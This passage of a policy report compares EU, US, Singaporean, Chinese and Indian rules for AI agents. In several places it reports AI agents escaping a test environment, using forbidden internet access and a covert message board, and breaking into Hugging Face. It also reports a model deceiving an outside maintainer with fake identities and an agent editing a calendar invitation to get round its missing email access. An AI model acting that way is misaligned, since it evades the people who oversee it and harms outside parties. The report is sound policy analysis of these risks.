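The Act relies only partly on assessment at one time. Article 9 requires "continuous" risk management, and the Code requires monitoring after release. But developers classify and assess an agent before it goes on sale, and regulators get most of their information at that stage. A developer must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", a change that it did not plan for and that affects compliance. For example, the recruitment agent might keep a memory of past hires and gradually start to favour graduates of one university. It would then behave differently from when the developer assessed it, although nobody had modified it in the ordinary sense. Nannini and colleagues call this runtime behavioural drift, and one of the main problems they identify is how to distinguish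 drift that a developer anticipated from a substantial modification.

The Act divides duties among model developers, agent developers and deployers, who are usually easy to identify for an ordinary business product. The suppliers of an agent's tools are neither model developers nor agent developers, so the Act mostly leaves their duties to contracts. Reed and colleagues found that no single party has complete knowledge of the system. They would keep the regulated user primarily responsible but also consider how much developers and integrators shaped the risk.

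The Act's scope also seems too narrow for agents such as OpenClaw, which is open source. The Act largely exempts free and open-source AI systems unless they are high-risk, involve a prohibited practice or come under the transparency rules. Someone who runs OpenClaw for personal errands is not a deployer under the Act. The company that trained the underlying model has duties, but it may be the only party with substantial ones, even though the agent can read a family's tax return and send messages to strangers.

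### The case that the Act already covers agents

Defenders of the Act can fairly reply that lawmakers deliberately wrote broad duties and left the details to standards and guidance, which are easier to update. Nannini and colleagues write that the existing framework already addresses the risks of agents "in principle". For example, the draft standard on risk management requires developers to take a system's autonomy and adaptiveness into account, which can be done without a legal definition of an agent.

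The model duties are also a sensible way to deal with the worst outcomes. Gardhouse and colleagues accept that some risks are easier to reduce once, in the model, than in every agent that uses it. And it may be right that the Lyon agent is not high-risk. The most it can lose is roughly the limit on the company card, and a full compliance assessment for every travel assistant could cost more than it saves.

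How well this works depends on standards that are late. The standard on accuracy will set out metrics and methods, but no threshold at which an agent is accurate enough to sell. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable behavioural drift cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. This may show that the Act fits agents poorly, since developers have no clear way to comply. For recruitment, it is more persuasive to say that the law is working, because nobody should sell a recruitment agent whose criteria shift in ways its developer cannot trace. That argument holds only if a regulator can find the agents that break the rule, and it is much weaker for general assistants outside the high-risk category, to which the requirement would not apply.

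### Other EU laws that apply to the same agent

Nannini and colleagues sort agents into nine categories of use and list the laws each one triggers. They find that an agent's legal position depends on the field it works in, the actions it takes outside its own software, and whose rights those actions affect. Its internal design matters little, because most agents have the same basic structure.

A customer service agent that processes refunds must comply with data protection law and the AI Act's transparency rules, and with the Digital Services Act if it works on an online platform. It can become high-risk if it also feeds into credit or insurance decisions. If a coding agent's code ends up in software or a connected device, the agent may come under the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for these products. An accounting agent that gives investment advice falls under MiFID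 II, the EU's rules for investment services. A recruitment agent is high-risk and also subject to the data protection rules on automated decisions. The revised Product Liability Directive, on compensation for defective products, may also apply.

The researchers therefore advise developers to begin with a complete list of what the agent does, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. This is sensible for a product with a fixed purpose, but the developer of a general assistant would have trouble completing the list, for the same reason that it has trouble stating an intended use.

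The overlap partly answers the complaint that the AI Act leaves agents unregulated, because some of these other laws already apply to agents that are not high-risk. One event can also raise questions under several laws. If a software flaw lets the recruitment agent leak applicants' files, the AI Act, data protection law and the Cyber Resilience Act could all be relevant. Some of these laws may change. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the Commission's proposed amendments to data protection, cybersecurity and data-sharing laws are still under negotiation.

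### Timetable and guidance

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. It postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems days before most of them were due to apply. A major reason was that the technical standards were late, and companies would have had to comply without them.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions |
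| August 2025 | Duties on new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission enforcement of the model duties; new transparency rules |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth prohibition, on AI that makes non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material; marking of AI-generated content for systems already on the market in August |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, including recruitment |
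| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

In December 2026, the Act's duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply to the developer of a recruitment agent. For agents already on the market by December 2027, they will apply only if the agent's design later changes significantly. This gives developers a reason to release products early. It also raises the question of whether an agent whose behaviour has drifted on its own has changed its design.

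There is little official guidance on agents. The Commission states on its help desk for the Act that an agent will contain at least a general-purpose model and will usually count as an AI system. This supports the view that the Act covers agents, but it does not explain how a company should comply. Nannini and colleagues note that the Commission describes this view as "only preliminary", and that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, had published nothing specifically on agents by early 2026. Draft guidelines have since clarified which systems count as high-risk, but they do not cover compliance. In *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) expect further guidance on compliance.

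Gardhouse and Oueslati want the AI Office to answer three questions for model developers: how far they must foresee the agents that others will build, what counts as adequate protection against loss of control, and who must deal with harm that arises only when agents interact. Answers would be useful because the duties concerned already apply. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that members of an official advisory forum met in November and discussed two possible subjects for their future work, agents and AI companions.

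### Enforcement so far

The AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models, while national authorities mostly enforce the high-risk rules. When one company makes both the model and the agent, the AI Office supervises both. It would therefore be the only supervisor of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. For a HubSpot agent built on an OpenAI model, a national authority would supervise the agent and the AI Office would supervise the model. If something went wrong, the two authorities would first have to work out whether the agent or the model had caused it.

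Since 2 August the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information, examine models, order corrections and impose fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. A company that refuses a request or blocks an evaluation risks a fine for that alone, the lawyer Elisabetta Righini told The Next Web. Earlier in the year, without these powers, the Commission spent months asking Anthropic for access to its Mythos model before the company agreed.

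The Commission first used its powers in late August, when it sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the summer's incidents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In November the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since.

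On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission has not announced a fine in either case.

Staffing may limit how many such cases the AI Office can handle. Its evaluation unit had 36 people in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), and Fortune (2026) reported plans to add 38 staff to the office. Gardhouse and colleagues compare it with METR, a private organisation of about 30 staff that mainly tests what the most advanced models can do as agents. They put base pay for senior technical roles at $52,000 to $109,000 in the AI Office and $126,000 to $175,000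 at the UK's AI Security Institute. Leading AI companies pay far more than either.

The investigations would also test the Act's scope. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, and lawyers told Euronews that the summer's incidents fall under this exemption. Bloomberg's sources argued that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The text lends some support to both views. Article 55 covers systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale or use, and the exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, although neither company had meant its agents to reach real systems.

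Whether the exemption applies may differ between the two companies. OpenAI seems to have the stronger case, because it never planned to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 to selected customers, so its case could depend largely on whether the model was already on the EU market when the test took place.

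## The United States: federal bills, state laws and agent standards

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act. As of December 2026, the binding safety duties on developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models come from state law. Congress has three serious proposals to regulate these developers, none of which is law. General laws on hacking, fraud and negligence were not written with agents in mind, but they can also apply to what agents do.

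### Federal policy without a statute

The Trump administration began by removing rules. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) mentions the repeal of the previous administration's AI policies and a December 2025 order meant to reduce the cost of complying with differing state laws. That order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order only directs federal agencies, so state laws stay in force unless Congress overrides them (pre-emption) or a court strikes them down.

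The administration became more interested in safety in 2026. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the change to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability. In June the president signed Executive Order 14409. It encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to a model 30 days before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Earlier drafts set the period at 90 days. The order also creates a classified process for testing models' cyber capabilities. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* links this process to the label "covered frontier model".

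This system may be less voluntary in practice than the order's wording implies. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the three bills in *The strongest AI bills yet*, written for the newsletter Transformer. They write that requiring government approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that officials used a "previously uninvoked policy tool" over Anthropic's Fable model after an evaluation Cato calls unclear and debatable. A developer that expects such pressure may behave as though it needed a licence, but it has no published checklist to satisfy, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat every company alike.

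In September the White House chose another voluntary arrangement, an accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the launch to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The companies have since agreed to form internal teams to monitor model safety, hire external auditors and announce a roadmap for technical controls, all by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that no deadline applies to the auditors' work itself. An internal team might well have helped OpenAI, which missed early signs of trouble before the Hugging Face break-in. But the accord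 gives no regulator a way to act if a company ignores its auditor's findings.

### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to resemble SB 53, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has enacted a broadly similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

SB 53 applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Most of its duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must also regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

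The law therefore covers OpenAI and Anthropic. It would not normally cover HubSpot, which builds its agents on another company's model, or the foundation that maintains OpenClaw. The employer in the Lyon example also has no duties under the law, whatever limit it sets on the company card.

The definition of catastrophic risk takes autonomous action into account. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of three things:

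- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

An agent could do either of the last two without anyone asking it to. The scale of harm in the definition is far beyond anything that happened in July, though, and the duty to report incidents has a similar limit. SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" as one of four events:

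- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

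*Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, finds that in both states the definition generally requires actual harm but also includes deception aimed at the developer. An agent's action does not count merely because it was unauthorised. An agent that emptied a customer's bank account would not trigger a report unless the case also met one of these conditions. The fake identities that Mythos 5 used in the UK test probably would not trigger one either, because they deceived an outside maintainer rather than Anthropic.

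Such a narrow definition is defensible. Legislators wanted to learn about catastrophic risks, and a duty to report every wrong booking would make the few important reports hard to find. But the definition leaves out near misses in which nobody gets hurt, and these can be the best warning of a disaster. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses for this reason.

California gives companies 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours. The state laws cap penalties at between $1 million and $3 million, according to *A view from DC*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. These sums are small for companies with revenue above $500 million, so the laws probably depend more on publicity and reputation than on fines.

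The two laws require companies to report much the same incidents, and a company that met New York's deadline would usually meet California's too. Complying with both sets of reporting rules therefore seems a modest burden, despite the administration's complaint about inconsistent state rules. The argument for a single federal law would be stronger if many more states passed laws with different definitions.

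### Three proposals in Congress

Federal lawmakers have changed their approach to state laws several times this year. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would have overridden many of them. Bullock thought it was the best federal framework yet for frontier safety, but harmful overall because it would override state laws. In July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act. It would have overridden only new state laws on audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models, according to Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the Foundation for American Innovation.

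The bill was introduced in the same week that OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. One of the sponsors, Erin Houchin, cited the escape in a statement from Rep. Lori Trahan's office and said such incidents "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". The House referred the bill to two committees. Eleven other AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

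Senate negotiators were meanwhile drafting a bill that would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026)). A coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies asked senators for binding federal standards, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go further (ARI (2026)). Its letter cited the summer's "multi-agent AI incidents".

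The current proposals are closer to what the coalition wanted. Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, and Obernolte is no longer formally a sponsor. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. The SAFE AI Act, from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, is still a discussion draft. Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three proposals would override stronger state laws.

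| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | New regulator in the Commerce Department | New regulator in the Commerce Department | New regulator in the Commerce Department |
| Who evaluates models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Power to block | Yes | Yes; every advanced model needs approval before release | Yes, including emergency orders to halt |
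| Federal safety standards | None that bind | Approval conditions for each release | Set by the government and binding |
| Liability to third parties | None reported | None reported | Developers liable for models' unintended actions |
| Start date | In the July version, three sets of rules due within 180 days | None reported | Emergency powers almost at once; most measures after 18 months |
| Autonomous action | In the July version, duty to report loss of control | Addressed through approval of the model | Liability, and required levels of human oversight |

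Unlike the state laws, the July version of the FRONTIER Act would treat "loss of control" as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) also lists a model deceiving its developer as a critical safety incident, on much the same terms as SB 53. Developers would report incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would also license the verification organisations. A regulator could therefore learn that an agent had escaped even if it did no damage, provided the developer recognised the escape as a loss of control.

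Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest proposal, and its liability rule comes closest to regulating what agents do. It would help victims whose negligence claims are weak because nobody foresaw the agent's method, and it would give developers a reason to train models that stop before harming outsiders. Cases would be harder when other people contributed to the loss. If an OpenClaw owner switches off the safeguards and the agent then damages a stranger's server, it isn't obvious that the company that trained the model should pay for all the damage.

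The draft would also let the government limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require "meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this could allow officials to ban fully automated AI research. The draft would affect routine business agents less, where the usual question is whether a person approves each payment.

All three proposals focus on advanced models and their developers. They are better suited to addressing dangerous capabilities than the everyday failures of OpenClaw, and they would probably not cover a small model with access to a company's bank account.

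These bills will lapse if they have not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control the new Congress, which should help, but the president can veto a bill and his administration has so far preferred voluntary agreements. Even if the SAFE AI Act became law in January 2027, most of its measures would not take effect until July 2028 because of an 18-month delay.

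### Standards for agents

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, develops technical guidance and has no power to fine AI companies. In February 2026, its AI centre launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents from different companies work together, and research on agents' security and identity.

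Its early publications mostly gathered evidence. In January, the centre had already asked companies and researchers how attackers exploit agents, including through prompt injection, and how to limit and monitor what agents can access. A concept paper in February covered identity and authorisation, meaning how a computer system can tell which agent is making a request, for whom, and with what permissions. A good standard might let the hotel in the Lyon example recognise an agent's booking.

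The detailed guidance takes longer. NIST has been working on "overlays", which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular uses of AI, and it plans separate overlays for single agents and for groups of agents. Formal standards also need agreement among companies and standards bodies. None of the initiative's early documents contains a finished standard that a developer could use to show that an agent is safe.

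NIST's March 2026 report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, explains some of the difficulty. It draws on practitioner workshops and a review of research, and divides monitoring into six kinds: whether a system works as intended, whether the service runs reliably, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with rules, and its large-scale effects. The report describes several problems, including logs scattered across systems, a shortage of trusted guidelines, and human reviewers struggling to keep up as AI use grows. These problems apply strongly to agents, since one task may leave records with a model developer, an employer and several websites. The report sets no requirements, and it covers systems already in use, whereas the July incidents happened in tests.

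Voluntary standards can still become legally binding, most directly through a contract. Suppose a bank's contract for a customer service agent requires the supplier to follow NIST's guidance on agent identity. If the supplier ignores the guidance, it breaches the contract, and the bank can claim damages or cancel.

Government procurement does the same thing on a larger scale. NIST publishes SP 800-171 as guidance on protecting sensitive government information, but standard terms in defence contracts require many suppliers to follow it. A supplier that falsely claims to comply can face penalties under the False Claims Act, the federal law against defrauding the government. Federal agencies could similarly require suppliers to follow a future agent standard, without a new act of Congress.

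Courts and legislatures can also rely on standards. In a negligence case, a standard can serve as evidence of reasonable care, though following it does not guarantee a win. Texas has written NIST's guidance on generative AI into a statutory defence for companies that find their own violations through internal review. California's SB 53 requires developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks, and the state can penalise them for breaking those frameworks. If a developer promised in its framework to follow a voluntary agent standard, California could therefore enforce that promise.

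The guidance's influence depends largely on whether buyers and courts trust the organisation behind it. The Commerce Department's AI centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. The SAFE AI Act would make these concerns more serious because it would give the centre power over developers.

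### The Hugging Face break-in under each set of rules

OpenAI's July test shows how much the choice of law matters, because the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was for internal research. The table shows how each set of rules would have applied if it had been fully in force at the time.

| Rules | Before the test | After the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | Publish and follow a safety framework; summarise risks from internal use for the state | Report within 15 days, if the incident qualifies |
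| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Publish and follow a safety framework | Report within 72 hours, if the incident qualifies |
| Executive Order 14409 | Nothing compulsory for OpenAI | Nothing compulsory for OpenAI |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Maintain a framework that meets federal minimum requirements; undergo outside audits | Report a loss of control; the government could suspend the model |
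| MONITOR Act | No release approval needed for a model that stays internal | The regulator could refuse to approve a later release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government testing before internal deployment | Possible emergency halt; liability to Hugging Face |

SB 53 applied to OpenAI but probably did not require it to report the incident. Nobody was injured, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. The remaining ground for a report would be that the agents deceived OpenAI. Their message board and forbidden internet access might count as subverting its controls, but exploiting a software flaw is not necessarily deception. OpenAI could also argue that a hacking test was designed to elicit this sort of behaviour, although it had asked the agents to attack test targets, not to escape. A breach of OpenAI's own framework would be a separate violation, and whether one occurred depends on what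 the framework promised about monitoring internal tests.

A shorter reporting deadline would have changed little. OpenAI announced the break-in two days after the alert that led to its investigation, which is within even New York's 72-hour limit. The more important date is late May, when one of its teams saw forbidden internet access. If the law had required a report of that escape within 15 days, it would have been due by mid-June, about a month before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. The July version of the FRONTIER Act might have required such a report, because it covers loss of control without injury. But that requirement would have helped only if OpenAI's staff had understood what they were seeing.

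The FRONTIER and SAFE proposals would also cover more of a company's internal work than rules that begin at release. The July bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), provides for oversight of "the development and deployment" of frontier AI, which avoids much of the kind of argument the EU faces over whether its law covers internal research. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the company before internal deployment. But the break-in happened during an evaluation, and it is debatable whether running an evaluation counts as deployment. The evaluators would also need their own secure test systems, and the UK's experience in July suggests that a government body can fail to secure them too.

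For Hugging Face, the SAFE AI Act would matter most in deciding who pays to rebuild its machines. Hugging Face can already sue OpenAI, and California's AB 316 would prevent OpenAI from arguing in its defense that the AI acted autonomously, but Hugging Face would still have to prove the rest of its case. The Act's liability rule would make an unintended attack on an outside company grounds for making the developer pay.

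## Singapore, China and India: guidance written for agents

Singapore began with the organisations that use agents, whereas the bills in Congress focus on companies that train the most advanced models. Singapore's minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, launched IMDA's framework for agentic AI in Davos on 22 January 2026. Her ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), describes the framework as the first comprehensive guide of its kind in the world. China followed in May with a national policy on agents. In India, the most detailed work on agents is a research paper by the lead writer of the government's general AI guidelines.

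Some governments have addressed AI agents, but very little of this material creates a duty that a court or regulator could enforce.

### Singapore's framework

IMDA revised the framework in May after more than 60 companies sent feedback. It covers any organisation that deploys agents, whether it builds or buys them. The advice has four parts: limit the risks before launch, make people accountable, add technical controls, and give users what they need to use the agent responsibly.

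Some of the advice would make little sense for a chatbot. IMDA wants each agent to have its own identity that other systems can verify and that belongs to a named person or department. A central register should list every agent and its permissions, so that forgotten agents don't keep running. An agent should have no more authority than the person it acts for.

IMDA also covers multi-agent risks, which few of the policy documents in MIT's map address. In one of its examples, a customer service agent offers refunds to close complaints quickly while another agent blocks refunds to protect revenue. IMDA suggests that agents share less memory and exchange messages in a fixed format instead of free text, which leaves less room for stray instructions. It acknowledges that outcomes become harder to test once agents from different organisations interact.

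The revised version also applies the framework to OpenClaw, the agent that can use almost everything on its owner's computer. IMDA advises organisations not to run it unmodified on systems that handle sensitive data or financial transactions, and not to install it on anyone's main work or personal device if that device holds sensitive data. IMDA also advises splitting the work among several agents with narrow permissions.

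### A bank with a payments agent

Suppose a bank in Singapore wants to offer business customers an agent that reads and pays their invoices. Under the framework, the bank would first ask whether it needs an agent. Payments are hard to reverse, the agent would handle confidential data, and the invoices come from outsiders who could hide instructions in them. Ordinary software with fixed rules might be better for a monthly rent payment.

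If the bank went ahead, it would limit the agent's access before launch. The agent might be able to read invoices and prepare payments to approved suppliers, up to a daily limit, but not add a supplier or change an account number. IMDA describes a similar design at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company that uses an agent for its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that sets which staff records the agent may use and the maximum it may transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those limits, and the agent never receives salaries or bank details. These restrictions make hidden instructions much less dangerous, although a wrong payment within the limits could still go through.

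The bank would then decide who is responsible for what. Senior managers would approve the uses, a product team would test and monitor the agent, and a security team would try to break it. Contracts with the model developer and other suppliers would cover security, performance and data protection. A person would approve large or unusual payments, based on a short request that explains the risk. If nobody was available, the system would refuse the payment.

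Before launch, testers would check that the agent uses the right tools in the right order and asks for approval when it should. They would also attempt forbidden payments to see whether the controls block them. The bank would start with a small group of customers, log every action, and set alerts for events such as repeated attempts to reach a blocked account. It would tell customers what the agent can do, which data it can see and what they must check themselves. Bank staff would need training, and enough practice to do the agent's work if it failed.

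Organisations in IMDA's case studies often give agents less power than this. OCBC, a large Singapore bank, uses them at its private banking subsidiary to draft memos on the source of customers' wealth, but people make the decisions. Dayos, a software company, sorts its internal IT requests by how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent resolves about 60% of requests without an engineer. It proposes a fix for another 30%, which an engineer must approve, and it is not allowed to handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. By those criteria, a payments agent would probably need approval for most of what it does.

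A bank that ignored this advice would face no penalty under the framework, only the general legal accountability that Conventus Law describes. A customer who lost money could rely on the contract or sue for negligence, and the Monetary Authority of Singapore could enforce its own rules for banks. The framework also lets each organisation decide whether the risk remaining after its precautions is tolerable. That is reasonable when the organisation bears the loss, but less so when a mistake would empty a customer's account.

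### China's policy on agents

On 8 May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and two other government bodies, one responsible for economic planning and one for industry, issued Implementation Opinions on agents. The opinions aim to regulate agents and to boost their innovative development, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). The newsletter Geopolitechs published a full translation in *China's first policy framework for AI agents*.

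The Opinions call for clear boundaries between decisions that only the user may make, those an agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those it may make alone. In every case, users keep the final say and the right to know what the agent is doing. The boundaries have not yet been set, so a developer of a payments agent could not tell from the text whether a €50 invoice needs the customer's approval.

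Supervision is meant to vary by setting. In sensitive sectors, regulators will decide where companies may use agents and can require filings, testing and product recalls. For office work and entertainment, the government expects to rely mainly on self-assessment, platform rules and industry self-regulation. The translated text contains no penalties or start date, and many of its provisions direct agencies to "explore" or "study" something. The Opinions are therefore best read as instructions to prepare rules. Companies may act on them anyway, because the same agencies already supervise much of their business.

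Much of the document is industrial policy. It lists 19 areas for deployment, including courts, hospitals and power grids. It also carries out an earlier plan for more than 70% of the population or market (the translation is unclear) to adopt agents and similar products by 2027. Officials who must both promote and restrain agents may find it hard to delay a popular product.

Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts consider catastrophic scenarios overstated because people can limit an agent's computing power, spending and permissions, or switch it off. This is a good argument for the payments agent, whose losses can't exceed its spending ceiling. The July incidents weaken it for more capable systems, since OpenAI's agents escaped a closed test environment through previously unknown flaws.

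### Restrictions on OpenClaw and other measures

OpenClaw became popular in China in March 2026, when traffic from Chinese internet addresses rose by 1,436% in a month, according to Li and colleagues. State agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, then received notices warning them not to install it on office devices. Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) reports that some staff who had already installed it had to tell their superiors, so that it could be checked and perhaps removed. Some employees could not install it even on personal phones that used the company network, according to The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026).

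These details come from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg, and Reuters could not immediately verify them (Parashuraman, 2026, *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*). If the reports are accurate, the notices served as workplace orders for some state employees but did not ban OpenClaw for private companies or the public. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* also mentions two measures separate from the notices: security guidelines from the industry ministry's vulnerability database and a central bank warning about AI in finance.

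China has taken several other steps that affect agents, with very different legal force.

| Measure (2026) | Type | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Notices on OpenClaw, March | Workplace orders and warnings, as reported | State agencies and state-owned companies |
| Order to unwind the foreign purchase of Manus, April | Binding | Ownership of a company that makes a general-purpose agent |
| Implementation Opinions, May | Policy | Agents in general |
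| Interim Measures on humanlike AI, in force 15 July | Binding | Services that offer sustained emotional interaction |
| Industry pacts, July and November | Voluntary | Personal data; security, user protection and common standards |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, September | Guidance | AI safety, including risks from agents |

The binding measures have little to do with how agents use their tools. The Manus order, described in PolicyCN's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, came from the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks. The Interim Measures cover chatbots that act like people. They exclude workplace assistants and customer service bots, according to China Money Network's *China’s New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026), so they would not normally apply to a payments agent.

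The September framework sets out principles for AI safety, and China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) presents it as a response to agents in particular. The Opinions encourage self-regulation, and the industry pacts put it into practice. Baidu joined the July pact on personal data, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). A state research institute led the November pact, whose 20 founding organisations include Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists the November pact's eight commitments, which cover security, user protection and faster deployment of agents in industry.

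Courts may matter more than the pacts. China's Supreme People's Court has issued an Opinion under which the provider of AI software is liable only if it was at fault. Yablonskaya (2026) reports in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* that, under the official commentary, the more autonomously a system acts, the greater the duty of care its developer and provider have relative to the user. None of the other Chinese measures links a legal consequence to autonomy so directly.

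### The Indian working paper and the national guidelines

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published its AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025. They cover AI in general, are not binding, and favour using existing laws over passing a new AI statute for now. Four months later, their lead writer, Amlan Mohanty, addressed agents in *Governing AI Agents* (2026), a working paper for the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. The paper presents his own views, not government policy.

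He interviewed 15 experts from 11 organisations. Twelve work for commercial companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and none represents a regulator or a consumer group. The interviews are therefore more useful for learning where industry disagrees than what the public would accept.

Liability was the most disputed subject. Model developers wanted responsibility to sit close to where an agent acts, usually with the deployer. They argued that they can't see how customers use their models and that contracts often forbid them from looking. Deployers replied that the developers design the safeguards. The experts also disagreed about how much access agents should have. Some researchers at AI companies said agents work best with broad access to a user's systems, while a civil society expert warned that an agent able to read the screen could make encrypted messaging pointless.

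Mohanty's main idea is that harm from agents can spread through five levels: individuals, organisations, nations, society and relations between countries. His example is a bank with three linked agents. An attacker tricks the first, which checks new customers' identities, into opening accounts for people who do not exist. The second relies on those checks to approve loans. The third pays out the money, which leaves the country along with stolen customer data before any employee notices.

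The first steps are easy to believe because each agent relies on the one before it. An obvious remedy would be to make the lending agent check identities again. The later steps, from a bank fraud to a dispute between countries, need many more assumptions. The case is hypothetical, so it shows how harm could spread but not how often it does.

Some of Mohanty's smaller examples are more worrying for a bank that relies on permissions. He cites a case from Anthropic's comments to the US standards agency NIST, in which an agent without email access finds it can send a message by editing a calendar invitation. The agent stays within its permissions but gets around the limit its owner meant to set. Least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access it needs, works only if someone has thought about what each tool can do.

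Mohanty makes six proposals:

- Update risk assessments for agents, with help from voluntary incident reports that carry no punishment.
- Have leading AI companies and major deployers make voluntary commitments, and have independent bodies check them.
- Develop technical standards for identifying agents and tracing their actions.
- Build agents so that each step leaves a record linked to the one before, which investigators can follow back from a failure.
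- Give users control over permissions and over what an agent remembers.
- Coordinate between countries.

Mohanty considers voluntary commitments the most practical start because the technology changes quickly and companies do not agree on safeguards. One of his interviewees dismissed such promises as "trust me bro". Independent checks would partly answer that criticism, but a company could still decline to sign the commitments. Mohanty goes beyond voluntary commitments on one point, arguing that users should have a legal right to transfer their agent's accumulated information to another provider.

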